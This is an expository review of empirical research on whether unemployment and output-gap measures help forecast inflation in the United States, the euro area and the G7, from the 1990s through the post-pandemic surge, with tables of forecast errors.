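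Edge and Rudd then used the newer estimates to forecast average core PCE inflation over the next four quarters. The RMSE was 0.32 percentage points with real-time gaps and 0.30 with final ones, so hindsight made almost no difference. A univariate model's RMSE was 0.37, but the models with a gap had an advantage because they also used the actual later path of import prices. Edge and Rudd concluded that the gap could not really improve on a simple univariate forecast. However, their final estimates date from December 2006, before the financial crisis gave economists new reasons to revise potential output.

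Unemployment data can make the output gap easier to measure. Barbarino, Berge, Chen and Stella (2020), at the Federal Reserve Board, found that using the link between unemployment and output made real-time estimates of the gap more stable, although no model was best by every standard. For the euro area, Marcellino and Musso, in *The Forecasting Performance of Real Time Estimates*, found that real-time estimates of the gap did not help forecast inflation.

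Data revisions explain even less of the failure of the simple unemployment equation. Stock and Watson's version used the unemployment rate and an estimated constant, so it needed no estimate of potential output. It still forecast less accurately than the AR model for all five price indexes in 1993–2000. This could have resulted from an unnoticed fall in the NAIRU, but not from errors in the published data.

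### How much of the record could be chance

In the 2003 version of their paper, Orphanides and van Norden found that none of the twelve real-time gaps forecast significantly better than the AR model over the full period. They left significance tests out of the 2004 version because the standard theory assumes that data are never revised. In *Bootstrapping out-of-sample predictability tests with real-time data* (2024), Gonçalves, McCracken and Yao developed a method that allows for revisions. It uses a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many artificial data sets to estimate how much a result could vary by chance.

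Clark and McCracken had earlier used artificial data to find out how often a genuine Phillips curve would appear to fail. They first estimated an equation for inflation that included the output gap, using data for 1958 to 2001, and a second equation for the gap, as they explain in a working-paper version of their study (Clark and McCracken 2003). They fed random shocks into both equations to create an artificial history in which the gap's effect on inflation never changed. They then ran an ordinary pseudo out-of-sample test on that history, recorded the relative RMSE, and repeated the exercise many times.

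To judge whether each artificial result was statistically significant, they used the bootstrap to estimate what the test would produce if the gap had no effect. They estimated equations that left the gap out of the inflation forecast, then drew at random from those equations' errors to build 2,000 histories with no link between the gap and inflation. A result counted as evidence of a link if fewer than 10% of these histories produced a result at least as strong.

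The simulations show that forecast comparisons are noisy. For core CPI inflation over the next year, a stable relationship gave a median relative RMSE of 0.92 for 1977–2001, but 90% of the results fell between 0.79 and 1.03. A useful predictor could therefore forecast less accurately than the AR model even over 25 years. In periods of eight to thirteen years, the chance of this was as high as 30% in some cases. A test on year-ahead forecasts of the GDP deflator for 1977–1984 failed to detect the relationship more than a third of the time.

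Chance can therefore explain some poor results. In the actual data, using the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the gap, Clark and McCracken found a relative RMSE for the deflator of 0.90 in 1977–1984, 0.84 in 1985–1992 and 1.07 in 1993–2001. A stable relationship could produce all three figures, so they are weak evidence either that the Phillips curve was working well in 1985–1992 or that it had broken down in 1993–2001.

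Chance is a less plausible explanation for the core CPI results. With the same measure of the gap, the relative RMSE for 1993–2001 was far above the simulated range. Clark and McCracken reproduced the actual results much better when they assumed that the gap stopped affecting inflation in 1994. But they chose that date after trying many, and they did not regard the break as a definitive explanation. Standard tests were little help, because they detected such a break in only 26% of the deflator simulations that included one.

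The 2003 version attributed most of the poor forecasting record to changes in the output gap's effect on inflation. The published version, *The Predictive Content of the Output Gap for Inflation* (Clark and McCracken, 2006), still found a role for these changes but attributed a significant portion of the weak results to the low power of forecasting tests, which often miss a real relationship.

The main results in both versions of Clark and McCracken's paper used gaps calculated with hindsight, so they don't make the problems of measuring the gap in real time any less serious. In the 2003 version, they also tried a Hodrick-Prescott gap based only on past observations. It predicted inflation less well, and their simulations were less successful at explaining its uneven record.

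## The Great Recession and the 2010s: does unemployment help when it is far from normal?

In June 2008, Stock and Watson asked how a forecaster should respond to news of a two-point jump in unemployment. A much larger jump was already under way. American unemployment rose from 5.0% in December 2007 to 10.0% in October 2009, then fell to 3.5% by late 2019. Core PCE inflation moved far less, dropping from slightly above 2% before the recession to about 1% in 2010, then staying between 1% and 2% for most of the rest of the decade.

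Forecasters who cut their inflation forecasts in 2008 were right about the direction, but the larger errors came afterwards, when unemployment stayed high and inflation stopped falling. In June 2010, Goldman Sachs economists cited an output gap of 6.5% of GDP and expected core inflation to fall close to 0% by late 2011 (quoted in Dotsey, Fujita and Stark, 2017, *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*). The core CPI instead rose 2.2% during 2011. Economists called this the missing disinflation. Late in the decade they had the opposite puzzle, because unemployment fell below most estimates of the NAIRU and inflation barely rose.

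### The size of the missing disinflation

The puzzle is largest for an accelerationist Phillips curve, in which high unemployment makes inflation keep falling. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2013) estimated one in *Is The Phillips Curve Alive and Well After All?*, using data from 1960 to the third quarter of 2007 and average inflation over the previous four quarters as expected inflation. The equation predicted that CPI inflation would fall below zero in early 2009 and average below zero into 2011. Actual inflation averaged about 2%, so the predictions were more than two percentage points too low for about two years.

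Part of that predicted deflation came from the collapse in oil prices in late 2008, not from unemployment. The CPI plunged as a result, which lowered the four-quarter average for the next year. But when Coibion and Gorodnichenko replaced the average with professional forecasters' expectations, which stayed near 2%, the equation still predicted inflation of around zero for 2009 to 2011. They found the same pattern with the PCE index, the GDP deflator and both core indexes.

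These predictions started each quarter from the inflation that had actually occurred, so earlier errors did not build up as they would in a forecast made several years ahead. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, 9.6% in 2010 and 8.9% in 2011. For those rates, the line that Staiger, Stock and Watson fitted to 1962–1995 data predicts successive falls in inflation of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points. Starting from 2% in 2009, inflation would have reached about −2% in 2012, but core CPI inflation that year was about 2%.

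In *Inflation Forecasting* (2012), Stock and Watson compared six U.S. recessions since 1960 and found that, by the time unemployment peaked, core PCE inflation had fallen by an average of 0.37 points for each point that unemployment had risen. At that rate, a five-point rise in unemployment would lower inflation by about 1.9 points. Inflation fell by less than the average after the 2001 and 2007 recessions. The average also excludes the recession that began in 1973, when an oil shock initially pushed inflation up, so it makes the historical pattern look more reliable than it was.

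One suggestion was that the overall unemployment rate exaggerated the slack, because the long-term unemployed compete less for jobs and so hold wages down less. If so, wage growth should also have slowed by less than the equation predicted, but Coibion and Gorodnichenko found no such gap for wages. Dotsey and colleagues tested whether the idea improved forecasts by counting only people unemployed for 26 weeks or less. This lowered the typical error of their Phillips curve by less than 0.05 percentage points and did not change its rank among the models they compared.

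### Three repairs and the evidence for each

Laurence Ball and Sandeep Mazumder, whose 2011 paper helped establish the puzzle, proposed two changes to the equation. They measured underlying inflation by the median CPI, which ranks price changes across the consumer basket and takes the middle one, so a plunge in petrol prices hardly affects it. They also let the slope vary with the level and variance of inflation. Because changing prices is costly, firms do it less often when inflation is low and stable, and a fall in demand then takes longer to affect prices. A slope estimated largely on data from the 1970s and 1980s would therefore be too steep for 2009.

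With both changes, the curve no longer implied a much larger fall in inflation than had occurred. But Ball and Mazumder chose the changes after seeing the inflation they wanted to explain, and they used the actual path of unemployment, so their result shows that the curve could fit past inflation, not that it could forecast inflation. They could not say whether expectations were firm enough to prevent deflation over the next few years. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also doubted that a flatter slope explained the missing disinflation. They judged the statistical evidence for a flatter slope fragile, and the changes in slope they could estimate were too small to account for much of the missing disinflation.

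Coibion and Gorodnichenko kept the slope of the Phillips curve but changed the measure of expected inflation. Firms set prices, but no US survey measured firms' inflation expectations in numbers. Coibion and Gorodnichenko argued that managers of small and medium-sized firms probably think about inflation more like households than like professional forecasters. Before the recession, household expectations also explained inflation better than professional forecasts did. Household expectations in the University of Michigan's survey rose from a low of 2.5% in 2009 to around 4%. With a slope of −0.5, a rise of 1.5 points in expected inflation offsets three extra points of unemployment, which is enough to remove most of the predicted deflation.

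They traced the rise in expectations to the price of oil, which rose from less than $40 a barrel in early 2009 to more than $100 two years later. Drivers see petrol prices constantly, and people who spent more on petrol revised their inflation forecasts more when the oil price moved.

This evidence is a conditional forecast that uses future values of unemployment and household expectations. Even with the right equation, a forecaster in early 2009 would have needed to foresee that oil prices would more than double. Coibion and Gorodnichenko called the oil price rise a possible "lucky break for policymakers" and warned against counting on another in the next crisis. If they are right, the old equation's forecast of deflation was reasonable given what people knew in 2009, and it failed because of an oil shock.

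Stock and Watson changed the measure of unemployment instead. In 2010 they proposed the recession gap, which is the current unemployment rate minus its lowest quarterly rate over the current and previous eleven quarters. It can be calculated without an estimate of the NAIRU. In the last quarter of 2009, unemployment was 9.9% and its recent low was 4.5%, so the gap was 5.4 points. Two years later unemployment was still 8.6%, but the low of 4.5% had dropped out of the three-year window and the new low was 8.3%. The gap was down to 0.3 points, so the predicted downward pressure on inflation had shrunk too.

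Stock and Watson tested this repair by fixing the model's coefficients in August 2010 and comparing its predictions with the figures published over the next five quarters. The model, which also allows inflation to respond less to shocks when expectations are well anchored, captured the modest size of the disinflation. Unlike the other two repairs, this one had both its equation and its coefficients set before the data arrived. But the simulation appears to have used actual rather than forecast unemployment rates, and five quarters contain barely more than one independent observation of annual inflation. The recession gap also can't fall below zero, so it can't help predict whether very low unemployment will raise inflation.

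All three repairs account for the same few years, so this one episode can't show which of them a forecaster should use. But they imply different forecasts for the next slump. If oil prices had stayed at $40, the household-expectations equation would have predicted much lower inflation in 2011, while the recession gap would still have implied disinflation was nearly over.

### Testing whether a weak economy favors the Phillips curve

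Stock and Watson found in 2008, by inspecting plots, that Phillips curves forecast best when unemployment is more than 1.5 points from its trend. Dotsey and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested this formally. They forecast PCE inflation, including food and energy, averaged over the next two, four, six and eight quarters. They estimated every model on the latest sixty quarters of data and used unemployment and inflation figures as published at the time.

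Their basic Phillips curve measures the unemployment gap as the difference between unemployment and a smooth trend. They recalculated the trend at every date, adding five years of forecast unemployment to the end of the data to make it more stable. A second version has different coefficients when the gap is larger than 1.2 percentage points in either direction, which happened about a third of the time. They had hoped to estimate this threshold from the data, but no sixty-quarter window contained enough variation to do so.

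They compared both versions with the naive forecast and with an integrated moving average (IMA) model, a simpler relative of the UC-SV model. For each window, they estimated one value of *k*, the weight the IMA model puts on the latest surprise in inflation. The estimate was about 0.9 in the mid to late 1970s but close to zero by 2014, so a jump in inflation then hardly affected the forecast.

The table gives each forecast's RMSE relative to that of the IMA model.

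| Period and horizon | Naive forecast | Phillips curve | Phillips curve with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–2014, two quarters | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1969–2014, four quarters | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 1969–2014, six quarters | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1969–2014, eight quarters | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 1984–2014, two quarters | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 1984–2014, four quarters | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
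| 1984–2014, six quarters | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| 1984–2014, eight quarters | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.29 |

Over the full period, the basic Phillips curve beat the naive forecast at every horizon except the shortest, but it never beat the IMA model. After 1984 it lost to both at every horizon, and the losses to the IMA model were all statistically significant. The threshold version, designed to exploit large gaps, did even worse. A likely reason is that it has to estimate separate effects for large and small gaps from only fifteen years of data.

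These averages do not show how much unemployment contributes, because the comparison includes no AR model. An AR model would have the same disadvantage as the Phillips curve, since both start from the latest quarter's inflation. The test for differences between good times and bad is more informative, because a constant disadvantage cannot explain why one method improves relative to the other in recessions.

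Dotsey and colleagues used a test that the econometricians Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White published in 2006. Unlike the Diebold-Mariano test, the Giacomini-White test can ask whether something known about the economy predicts which method will be more accurate. The researcher calculates, for each forecast,

*difference = benchmark's squared error − Phillips curve's squared error*

which is positive when the Phillips curve comes closer, and then fits

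*difference = β₀ + β₁ × state of the economy*

If the two methods are equally accurate whatever the state of the economy, both coefficients are zero. If β₁ is positive and β₀ is negative, the Phillips curve is less accurate in ordinary times but more accurate once the state variable exceeds −β₀/β₁. A significant β₁ alone does not show that the Phillips curve is more accurate in recessions, because its relative accuracy can improve then and still be worse than the other method's.

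One of the state variables was the probability that professional forecasters gave to a fall in output. For forecasts four quarters ahead in 1969–2014, with the IMA model as the benchmark, β₀ was −0.90 and β₁ was 0.031 per percentage point. The difference is therefore −0.59 at a recession probability of 10%, where the IMA model is better, and +0.65 at 50%, where the Phillips curve is better. The break-even probability is 29%, compared with 14% when the benchmark is the naive forecast, which was easier to beat.

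Using the official recession dates gave a similar result against the naive forecast. Four quarters ahead, the Phillips curve's mean squared error was 2.64 lower than the naive forecast's during recessions and 0.13 higher at other times. Economists often don't know the official dates until long after a recession has started, but the survey probabilities were available at the time and still helped.

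Dotsey and colleagues found no case in which a large unemployment gap, in either direction, significantly improved the Phillips curve's forecasts relative to a benchmark. The Phillips curve usually did worse relative to the IMA model when the gap was larger. These results contradict Stock and Watson's plots, which used a trend calculated with hindsight and ended before the Great Recession. After 2009, the gap stayed large for years while inflation was steady.

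The Phillips curve's gains in recessions came mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s, and the largest were in forecasts made in 1975 and around the end of the 1982 recession. For 1984–2014, the coefficient on the recession probability (β₁) in the four-quarter comparison with the IMA model was −0.003, so a higher probability of recession no longer favored the Phillips curve. Dotsey, Fujita and Stark write in the abstract of the 2018 version, also titled *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, that any improvement "vanished over the post-1984 period".

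In the 2017 results for the period after 1984, the Phillips curve still improved significantly on the naive forecast at horizons of four quarters or more when the unemployment gap had been rising over the past year. A rising gap did not help it against the IMA model. The period contains only three recessions, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The estimated effect of the unemployment gap on predicted inflation was negative in the earlier windows, as the Phillips curve implies, but became statistically insignificant around 2000. In windows that included the Great Recession, it turned positive, so high unemployment raised the inflation forecast. The Phillips curve forecasts seem to have been more accurate than the benchmarks for part of the slump, but this can't count as a success for the theory because the effect had the wrong sign.

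Better estimates of the gap would not have changed the outcome. The Phillips curve's four-quarter RMSE for the full period fell from 1.65 to 1.59 percentage points when the gaps were calculated in hindsight, and for 1984–2014 it stayed at 1.28.

### Separating lasting unemployment from a sudden rise

The results so far suggest that inflation falls while unemployment is rising and stops falling once unemployment is high but no longer rising. An equation with a single slope can't represent this because it averages the strong effect at the start of a recession with the weak effect during the recovery. A long recovery pulls that average toward zero.

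Ashley and Verbrugge (2023), in *The Intermittent Phillips Curve*, split the unemployment rate into three parts that add up to the original rate. The highly persistent part contains movements that take more than four years to reverse, and they measure it relative to an estimate of the natural rate of unemployment. The moderately persistent part contains movements that take one to four years to reverse, and the transient part contains the rest. They calculate the split for each month using only unemployment figures up to that month and professional forecasts of unemployment for the following year.

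They then used the parts to predict inflation twelve months ahead, with separate coefficients for positive and negative values. They measured inflation by the trimmed-mean PCE rate, which excludes the largest price rises and falls each month. They expressed it as a deviation from long-run expected inflation, so the equation's forecasts tend to return to that expected rate, unlike those of an accelerationist curve. The table shows the estimates for 1985–2019.

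| Part of unemployment | Coefficient when positive | Coefficient when negative |
|---|---|---|
| Highly persistent | 0.03 | −0.29 |
| Moderately persistent | −1.81 | 0.23 |
| Transient | −0.53 | 0.07 |

Only the three negative coefficients are statistically significant. The moderately persistent part rises sharply at the start of a recession and returns to about zero soon after unemployment peaks. When it is half a point, it lowers predicted inflation by 0.9 points. Unemployment that has been one point too low for years raises predicted inflation by 0.3 points, but there is practically no effect when it has been three points too high for years.

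A conventional equation estimated on the same data had a single slope of −0.08, not significantly different from zero, and its coefficients changed significantly after 2006. Ashley and Verbrugge found no significant change in the unemployment coefficients of their model, and in their account the Phillips curve had not weakened.

The same estimates make the low inflation of the late 2010s less puzzling. In *Finding a Stable Phillips Curve Relationship*, an earlier version of the study, Ashley and Verbrugge (2020) calculated that unemployment 0.6 points below the natural rate would raise inflation by only about 0.14 points over a year. Their model predicted trimmed-mean inflation of 2.06% for the year to March 2019, and the actual rate was 1.94%. An effect this small is well within the normal error of an inflation forecast, so even a forecaster who knew the true coefficient would have gained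 little from using it.

To test their model on the Great Recession and the recovery, Ashley and Verbrugge estimated its coefficients on data for 1985 to 2006 and then predicted inflation for every month from January 2007 to December 2019. They gave the model the actual unemployment rates but no inflation data after 2006, for which it substituted its own earlier predictions. It reproduced the sharp fall in inflation, the partial rebound and the slow return toward long-run expectations. Its prediction for the end of 2019 was only about 0.3 percentage points too high. The conventional equation, given similar information, predicted inflation more than a full point too low from August 2010 to December 2013.

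### What the conditional success leaves unproved

This is a demanding test of whether the coefficients stayed the same, because errors in predicted inflation could have built up over thirteen years. But like any conditional forecast, it does not show what anyone could have predicted in December 2006, because the model used the later rise in unemployment that produced the dip in inflation.

This matters less for forecasts one year ahead, because the equation relates inflation over the coming year to current unemployment. Ashley and Verbrugge therefore also ran a pseudo out-of-sample test, re-estimating the model on successive twenty-year windows and forecasting from 2005 onward. The model was significantly more accurate over the whole test than both the naive forecast and the conventional Phillips curve. Its advantage over the naive forecast was clearest in the five-year periods ending between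 mid-2010 and mid-2012, and between early 2018 and mid-2019.

That result is stronger evidence than the simulation that unemployment helps predict inflation, and it conflicts with the findings of Dotsey and colleagues. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Trimmed-mean inflation excludes most of the oil price swings that dominate short-run movements in the overall PCE index. A twenty-year window is also more likely than a fifteen-year one to contain enough recessions to estimate their effect.

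The comparison still doesn't show how much of the gain came from unemployment. Ashley and Verbrugge compared their model with the naive forecast, the UC-SV model, a conventional Phillips curve and Stock and Watson's recession gap. None of these is their own equation without the unemployment terms. A tendency to return to long-run expected inflation was useful in years when inflation kept doing so, and the naive forecast lacks it. The conventional Phillips curve has it, but if its unemployment term made its forecasts worse, a model could beat it even if unemployment didn't help.

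The design also relied on hindsight. The four-year cutoff came from Stock and Watson's recession gap, which they had developed with the Great Recession in mind. The estimate of the natural rate uses both earlier and later data, although other estimates gave similar results. The test period contains only one deep recession, the one the model was meant to explain.

In the August 2020 version of their study, after the pandemic had pushed unemployment to 14.7% in April, Ashley and Verbrugge predicted that twelve-month trimmed-mean inflation would fall below −1.5% in mid-2021 and then begin to recover. The ten lowest forecasts in the Blue Chip survey of professional economists averaged 0.6% for core PCE inflation in the first quarter of 2021. Trimmed-mean inflation was about 2% in mid-2021, so the model's forecast was at least 3.5 percentage points too low, a larger miss than the conventional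 equation had made after 2009.

Some of the error may have come from the unemployment input. The forecast assumed that unemployment would decline slowly, but it fell to 6.7% by December 2020, mostly because employers recalled workers they had temporarily laid off. Ashley and Verbrugge later ended their sample in 2019, arguing that the extreme layoffs, fiscal stimulus and supply chain disruptions were reasons to treat the pandemic separately. *The intermittent Phillips curve* (2025), the published version of their study, still finds stable coefficients, and its abstract again reports accurate conditional forecasts through the Great Recession and recovery. But a forecaster in August 2020 had to decide whether the largest rise in unemployment since the 1930s was the kind that lowers inflation, and relying on the stable coefficients led to the wrong conclusion.

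## The euro area and other countries

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the United States, which had only one deep disinflation and one long boom with low unemployment in the decades tested. Other countries' records can show whether the forecasting failures of the 1990s were unique to the United States. But these records are not fully independent evidence, because oil shocks hit many countries at once and inflation fell across the rich world in the 1980s and 1990s.

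### Seven countries in the late 1990s

In *G-7 Inflation Forecasts*, Canova (2007) ran the same test on the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. He used data from 1980 onward and forecast CPI inflation for 1996 to 2000, re-estimating each model as new figures arrived. Nine simple models each used past inflation and one other predictor. The predictors were unemployment, employment growth, labor's share of income, the output gap, GDP growth, two measures of money growth, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and stock returns.

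The table shows RMSEs for forecasts one year ahead, relative to the RMSE of a forecast of no change in inflation. They are converted from Canova's mean squared errors. The Phillips curve column gives the best of his Phillips curve models for each country, which he could identify only once actual inflation was known. The ARIMA model forecasts inflation from its own past values and past forecast errors.

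| Country | Best Phillips curve | AR model | ARIMA model | Average of all nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Japan | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Germany | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| United Kingdom | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| France | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Italy | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Canada | 1.01 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.04 |

The Phillips curve beat the AR model everywhere except Canada, but the AR model was a weak benchmark that lost to the no-change forecast in four countries. The Phillips curve beat all three univariate forecasts only in the United Kingdom and France, by about 2% and 4%. Two years ahead, it beat all three in the United States, Germany, France and Canada, by roughly 2% to 10%. These are small gains for models chosen with hindsight, and the test covers only five separate years.

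Unemployment was the best of the nine predictors only in France. Employment growth did best in Germany and Italy, the output gap in the United States and Canada, money growth in Japan, and stock returns in the United Kingdom. When Canova repeated the test for 1991 to 1995, the ranking of the models often changed, so a forecaster in 1995 could not have relied on the model that had recently done best. The extra predictors also helped little with turning points. Of the 84 occasions across the seven countries when inflation could have turned a year ahead, the best models with one predictor called 59 correctly and the AR models 58.

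The average of all nine forecasts was more accurate than the no-change forecast in every country but Canada. However, four of the nine predictors are monetary or financial, so this result doesn't show how much slack contributed. Canova's most accurate model overall pooled data from all seven countries and let its coefficients change over time. Its median relative RMSE was 0.89 one year ahead and 0.77 two years ahead. A model that pooled the data but kept its coefficients fixed did about as well as the no-change forecast, so most of the gain seems to have come from combining pooling with changing coefficients.

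### Twenty-five years of euro area forecasts

The euro area offers a much longer test. Bańbura and Bobeica (2020), in *Does the Phillips curve help to forecast euro area inflation?*, a study from the European Central Bank (ECB), evaluated forecasts for 1994 to 2018. They forecast average inflation over the next four quarters, using the area's harmonized consumer price index without energy. Their basic equation is

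*next quarter's inflation − average = α × (this quarter's inflation − average) + β × next quarter's slack + error*

They calculated the average over the latest fifteen years and forecast slack from its own past values. They then repeated the calculation quarter by quarter to the end of the year.

Unlike the American equations that predict changes in inflation, this one predicts that inflation will move back toward its average. Suppose the average is 2.5%, inflation is 1.5%, α is 0.5 and there is no slack. The equation predicts 2.0% next quarter, 2.25% the quarter after, and about 2.3% for the year. If inflation stays at 1.5%, the forecast for the year is 0.8 points too high.

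Such an equation requires several other choices, and Bańbura and Bobeica tried most of the usual options. They used four forms, three estimation windows and three ways of choosing lags, which gives 36 versions for each measure of slack. No single choice consistently beat the others. The average of the 36 forecasts was more accurate than the basic equation's, especially in years when the basic equation did badly.

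Bańbura and Bobeica compared the forecasts with the naive forecast and the UC-SV model, which was slightly more accurate than the naive forecast. They plotted relative RMSEs over moving five-year windows instead of averaging them over fixed periods. The simple Phillips curves had higher RMSEs than the benchmarks before the launch of the euro in 1999, before the financial crisis of 2008, and after the euro area's sovereign debt crisis of the early 2010s. The difference was statistically significant only before 1999.

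They also compared these equations with otherwise identical ones that left out slack. Including the output gap made the forecasts modestly more accurate for most of the 25 years. Including the unemployment gap helped less consistently and made the forecasts worse toward the end of the period. This is some of the clearest evidence that slack can help predict inflation, but the evidence is stronger for output than for unemployment.

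### The trend mattered more than the slope

The simple equation failed in the 1990s because inflation was falling as countries prepared to join the euro, while its forecasts kept drifting up toward an average from years of higher inflation. Bańbura and Bobeica replaced the constant average with three alternatives.

Using the previous quarter's inflation produces an accelerationist curve, which worked best in the 1990s and early 2000s and improved again in the late 2010s. Professional forecasters' long-run expectations worked well for most of the test but were too high when inflation stayed low after 2013. The most dependable choice was a weighted average of past inflation that moves 5% of the way toward each new quarterly figure. This average adjusts slowly, so if it starts at 2% and inflation drops to 1%, it is still about 1.4% five years later. It still improved on a constant average in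 both the early and late years of the test.

More elaborate models added little to this. The least accurate of the newer models let all the coefficients change over time but had no explicit inflation trend. In models with one, letting the other coefficients change barely changed the RMSE. But a model that estimated the natural rate of unemployment together with the inflation trend beat the UC-SV model in the last years of the test.

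### Why official estimates of slack became useful

Bańbura and Bobeica tested sixteen measures of slack, including capacity utilization, short-term unemployment, business and consumer sentiment, and a broad unemployment rate that counts underemployed people and those only loosely attached to the labor force. An output gap from a simple filter was among the best predictors for most of the period. The unemployment gap from the same filter was misleading after 2013. Unemployment was falling quickly, so the gap suggested a tight labor market, but inflation stayed low.

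A filter can make this mistake after a long slump because it treats part of the slump as normal. Suppose unemployment stays at 12% for years and the filter's trend rises from 8% to 11%. When unemployment falls to 10%, it is below the trend, so the labor market looks tight, although unemployment is still two points above the old normal rate. The broad unemployment rate gave better forecasts in these years, but its history was short. Bańbura and Bobeica had to reconstruct the earlier figures from about fifty other series, which a forecaster at the time did not have.

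They also collected the estimates of slack that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund, the European Commission and the euro area's central banks had made at the time. These institutions estimate how much the economy could produce with its available workers and capital, then adjust the result by judgment. For most of the 2000s, forecasts based on their estimates were no more accurate than those based on the simple filter. After the area's recessions of 2008–2009 and 2011–2013, the institutions' estimates showed more remaining slack than the filter did, and forecasts based on them consistently beat the UC-SV model.

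This success came from a single recovery, and the estimates were available for too few years to show whether it would last. However, Bańbura and Bobeica confirmed their main results with data as first published for 2005 to 2018, a more favorable finding for real-time slack than Marcellino and Musso's earlier one for the euro area.

Bańbura and Bobeica (2023) reached the same main conclusions in the published version, which has the same title, but toned one down. In the working paper's abstract, they wrote that some specifications beat a univariate benchmark "most of the time". The published abstract keeps the claim but omits "most of the time".

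### Foreign prices and global slack

Bańbura and Bobeica added eight foreign or cost variables to their equations one at a time, including oil prices, import prices, exchange rates and American consumer prices. None reliably made the forecasts more accurate, even though such variables can explain a good deal of past inflation. Bańbura and Bobeica attribute this to the added variables being hard to forecast themselves. Their inflation measure also excluded energy, which removed the most direct effect of oil prices. Bereau, Faubert and Schmidt reached a similar result for the euro area in 2018.

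Including American inflation seemed to improve forecasts in the mid-2000s, but only in equations that assumed a constant average inflation rate. The gain disappeared when the equations included a moving trend, so American inflation had apparently been a proxy for the missing trend.

A country's inflation may also depend on global slack, because firms compete with foreign suppliers. If so, American forecasts might have deteriorated because they used only American slack. Kabukçuoğlu and Martínez-García (2015), in *What Helps Forecast U.S. Inflation?*, tested this with several measures of slack for groups of countries. Forecasts using global slack were significantly more accurate than those of an AR model only at short horizons in the late 1980s. Forecasts using domestic slack had also been significantly more accurate than the AR model's until about that time.

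Growth in money and credit across the G7 predicted American inflation better than the available measures of global slack did. Kabukçuoğlu and Martínez-García interpret money and credit as stand-ins for global slack, which statisticians measure badly. They may be right, but money and credit could also affect inflation in other ways, and they acknowledge that standard models do little to explain why credit should help. Their draft is also preliminary. It gives forecasters a reason to try global credit growth, but little reason to add the available measures of global slack.

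### Comparing one output gap with another

Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2026), in *Measuring the euro area output gap*, estimated the gap from a large set of economic and financial series. In a 2025 version, they tested their estimate in a simple equation that predicts inflation over the next four quarters from the latest quarter's inflation and the output gap. They also ran the equation with eight alternative gaps, most of them from statistical filters. The table shows the range of RMSEs for forecasts using their gap relative to forecasts using the alternatives. Only seven of the alternatives were available for the later period.

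| Inflation measure | Late 2015 to 2019 | 2022 to late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | 0.90–0.99 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Core | 0.82–1.01 | 0.87–0.90 |

The output gap estimated with credit data was usually the better predictor, and leaving out those data made its forecasts about 5% less accurate. But every equation in the comparison contains an output gap, so the study provides no evidence on whether slack improves on a univariate forecast. A relative RMSE of 0.82 shows that one gap did better than another, but both could still have produced worse forecasts than past inflation alone. The later period is also less than three years long.

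Barigozzi and colleagues explain the low inflation of the late 2010s differently. They estimate that output was about 2% above potential from 2017 until the pandemic, while core inflation was only about 1%. They attribute the low inflation to a fall in its trend, not to slack. If they are right, the official estimates may have improved Bańbura and Bobeica's forecasts partly by accident, because they overstated slack and this offset the forecasts' use of an inflation trend that was still too high. The two studies can't settle this because neither potential output nor trend inflation can be observed.

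### The euro area curve after the pandemic

Several recent studies find that the euro area's Phillips curve became steeper when inflation surged. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve*, by Neri, Conflitti and Lin, attributes this to firms changing their prices more often in 2021 and 2022, and finds that the steepening was temporary. *Revisiting The Phillips Curve In The Euro Area Post-Pandemic*, by Shamsfakhr (2026), finds that labor market tightness explains inflation after the pandemic better than conventional measures of slack do. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reviews work by Faber and Züllig, who also find a steeper curve in tight labor markets across eighteen countries but attribute most of the surge to other causes.

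These studies explain past inflation but do not test forecasts. A forecaster who had estimated the slope before the pandemic, when the curve was flat, would have given slack too little weight in 2021. Re-estimating the slope during the inflation surge risked giving slack too much weight afterwards. The ECB's *What regional data tell us about the euro area Phillips curve* (2026) used regional data from eleven countries over a longer period, 1999 to 2023, and found that on average inflation responds only modestly to slack.

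### What carries over from one country to another

Phillips curve forecasts failed in both the United States and the euro area when they relied on outdated estimates of normal conditions. In the United States in the late 1990s the outdated estimate was probably the NAIRU, and in the euro area it was the inflation trend. The forecasts were too high in both cases, even though unemployment was low in the United States and not in the euro area. In the G7 results, as in the American record, no predictor was reliably the best.

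More specific American findings carry over less well to the euro area. Stock and Watson's recession gap captured the modest American disinflation after 2009, but did no better than other measures in the euro area. Bańbura and Bobeica also found no link between recessions and the success of Phillips curve forecasts, even though their data include the area's double-dip recession. Dotsey and colleagues found such a link in American data, but mainly from before 1984, so it may not hold for weak economies in general.

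The evidence that slack helps predict inflation is stronger for the euro area than for the United States after 1992, but mainly when slack is measured by output rather than unemployment.

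## The inflation surge of 2021 to 2022 and the retreat that followed

From the early 1990s to 2020, American inflation varied too little for forecasters to tell good predictors from bad ones. In 2021 and 2022 it rose to its highest rate in forty years, and by early 2025 it had fallen most of the way back without a recession.

| Date | CPI inflation over 12 months | Unemployment rate | Vacancies per unemployed person |
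|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.1 |
| April 2020 | 0.3% | 14.7% | 0.2 |
| March 2022 | 8.5% | 3.6% | 2.0 |
| Early 2025 | 2.4% | 4.2% | 1.1 |
| November 2025 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 0.9 |
| Autumn 2026 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.1 |

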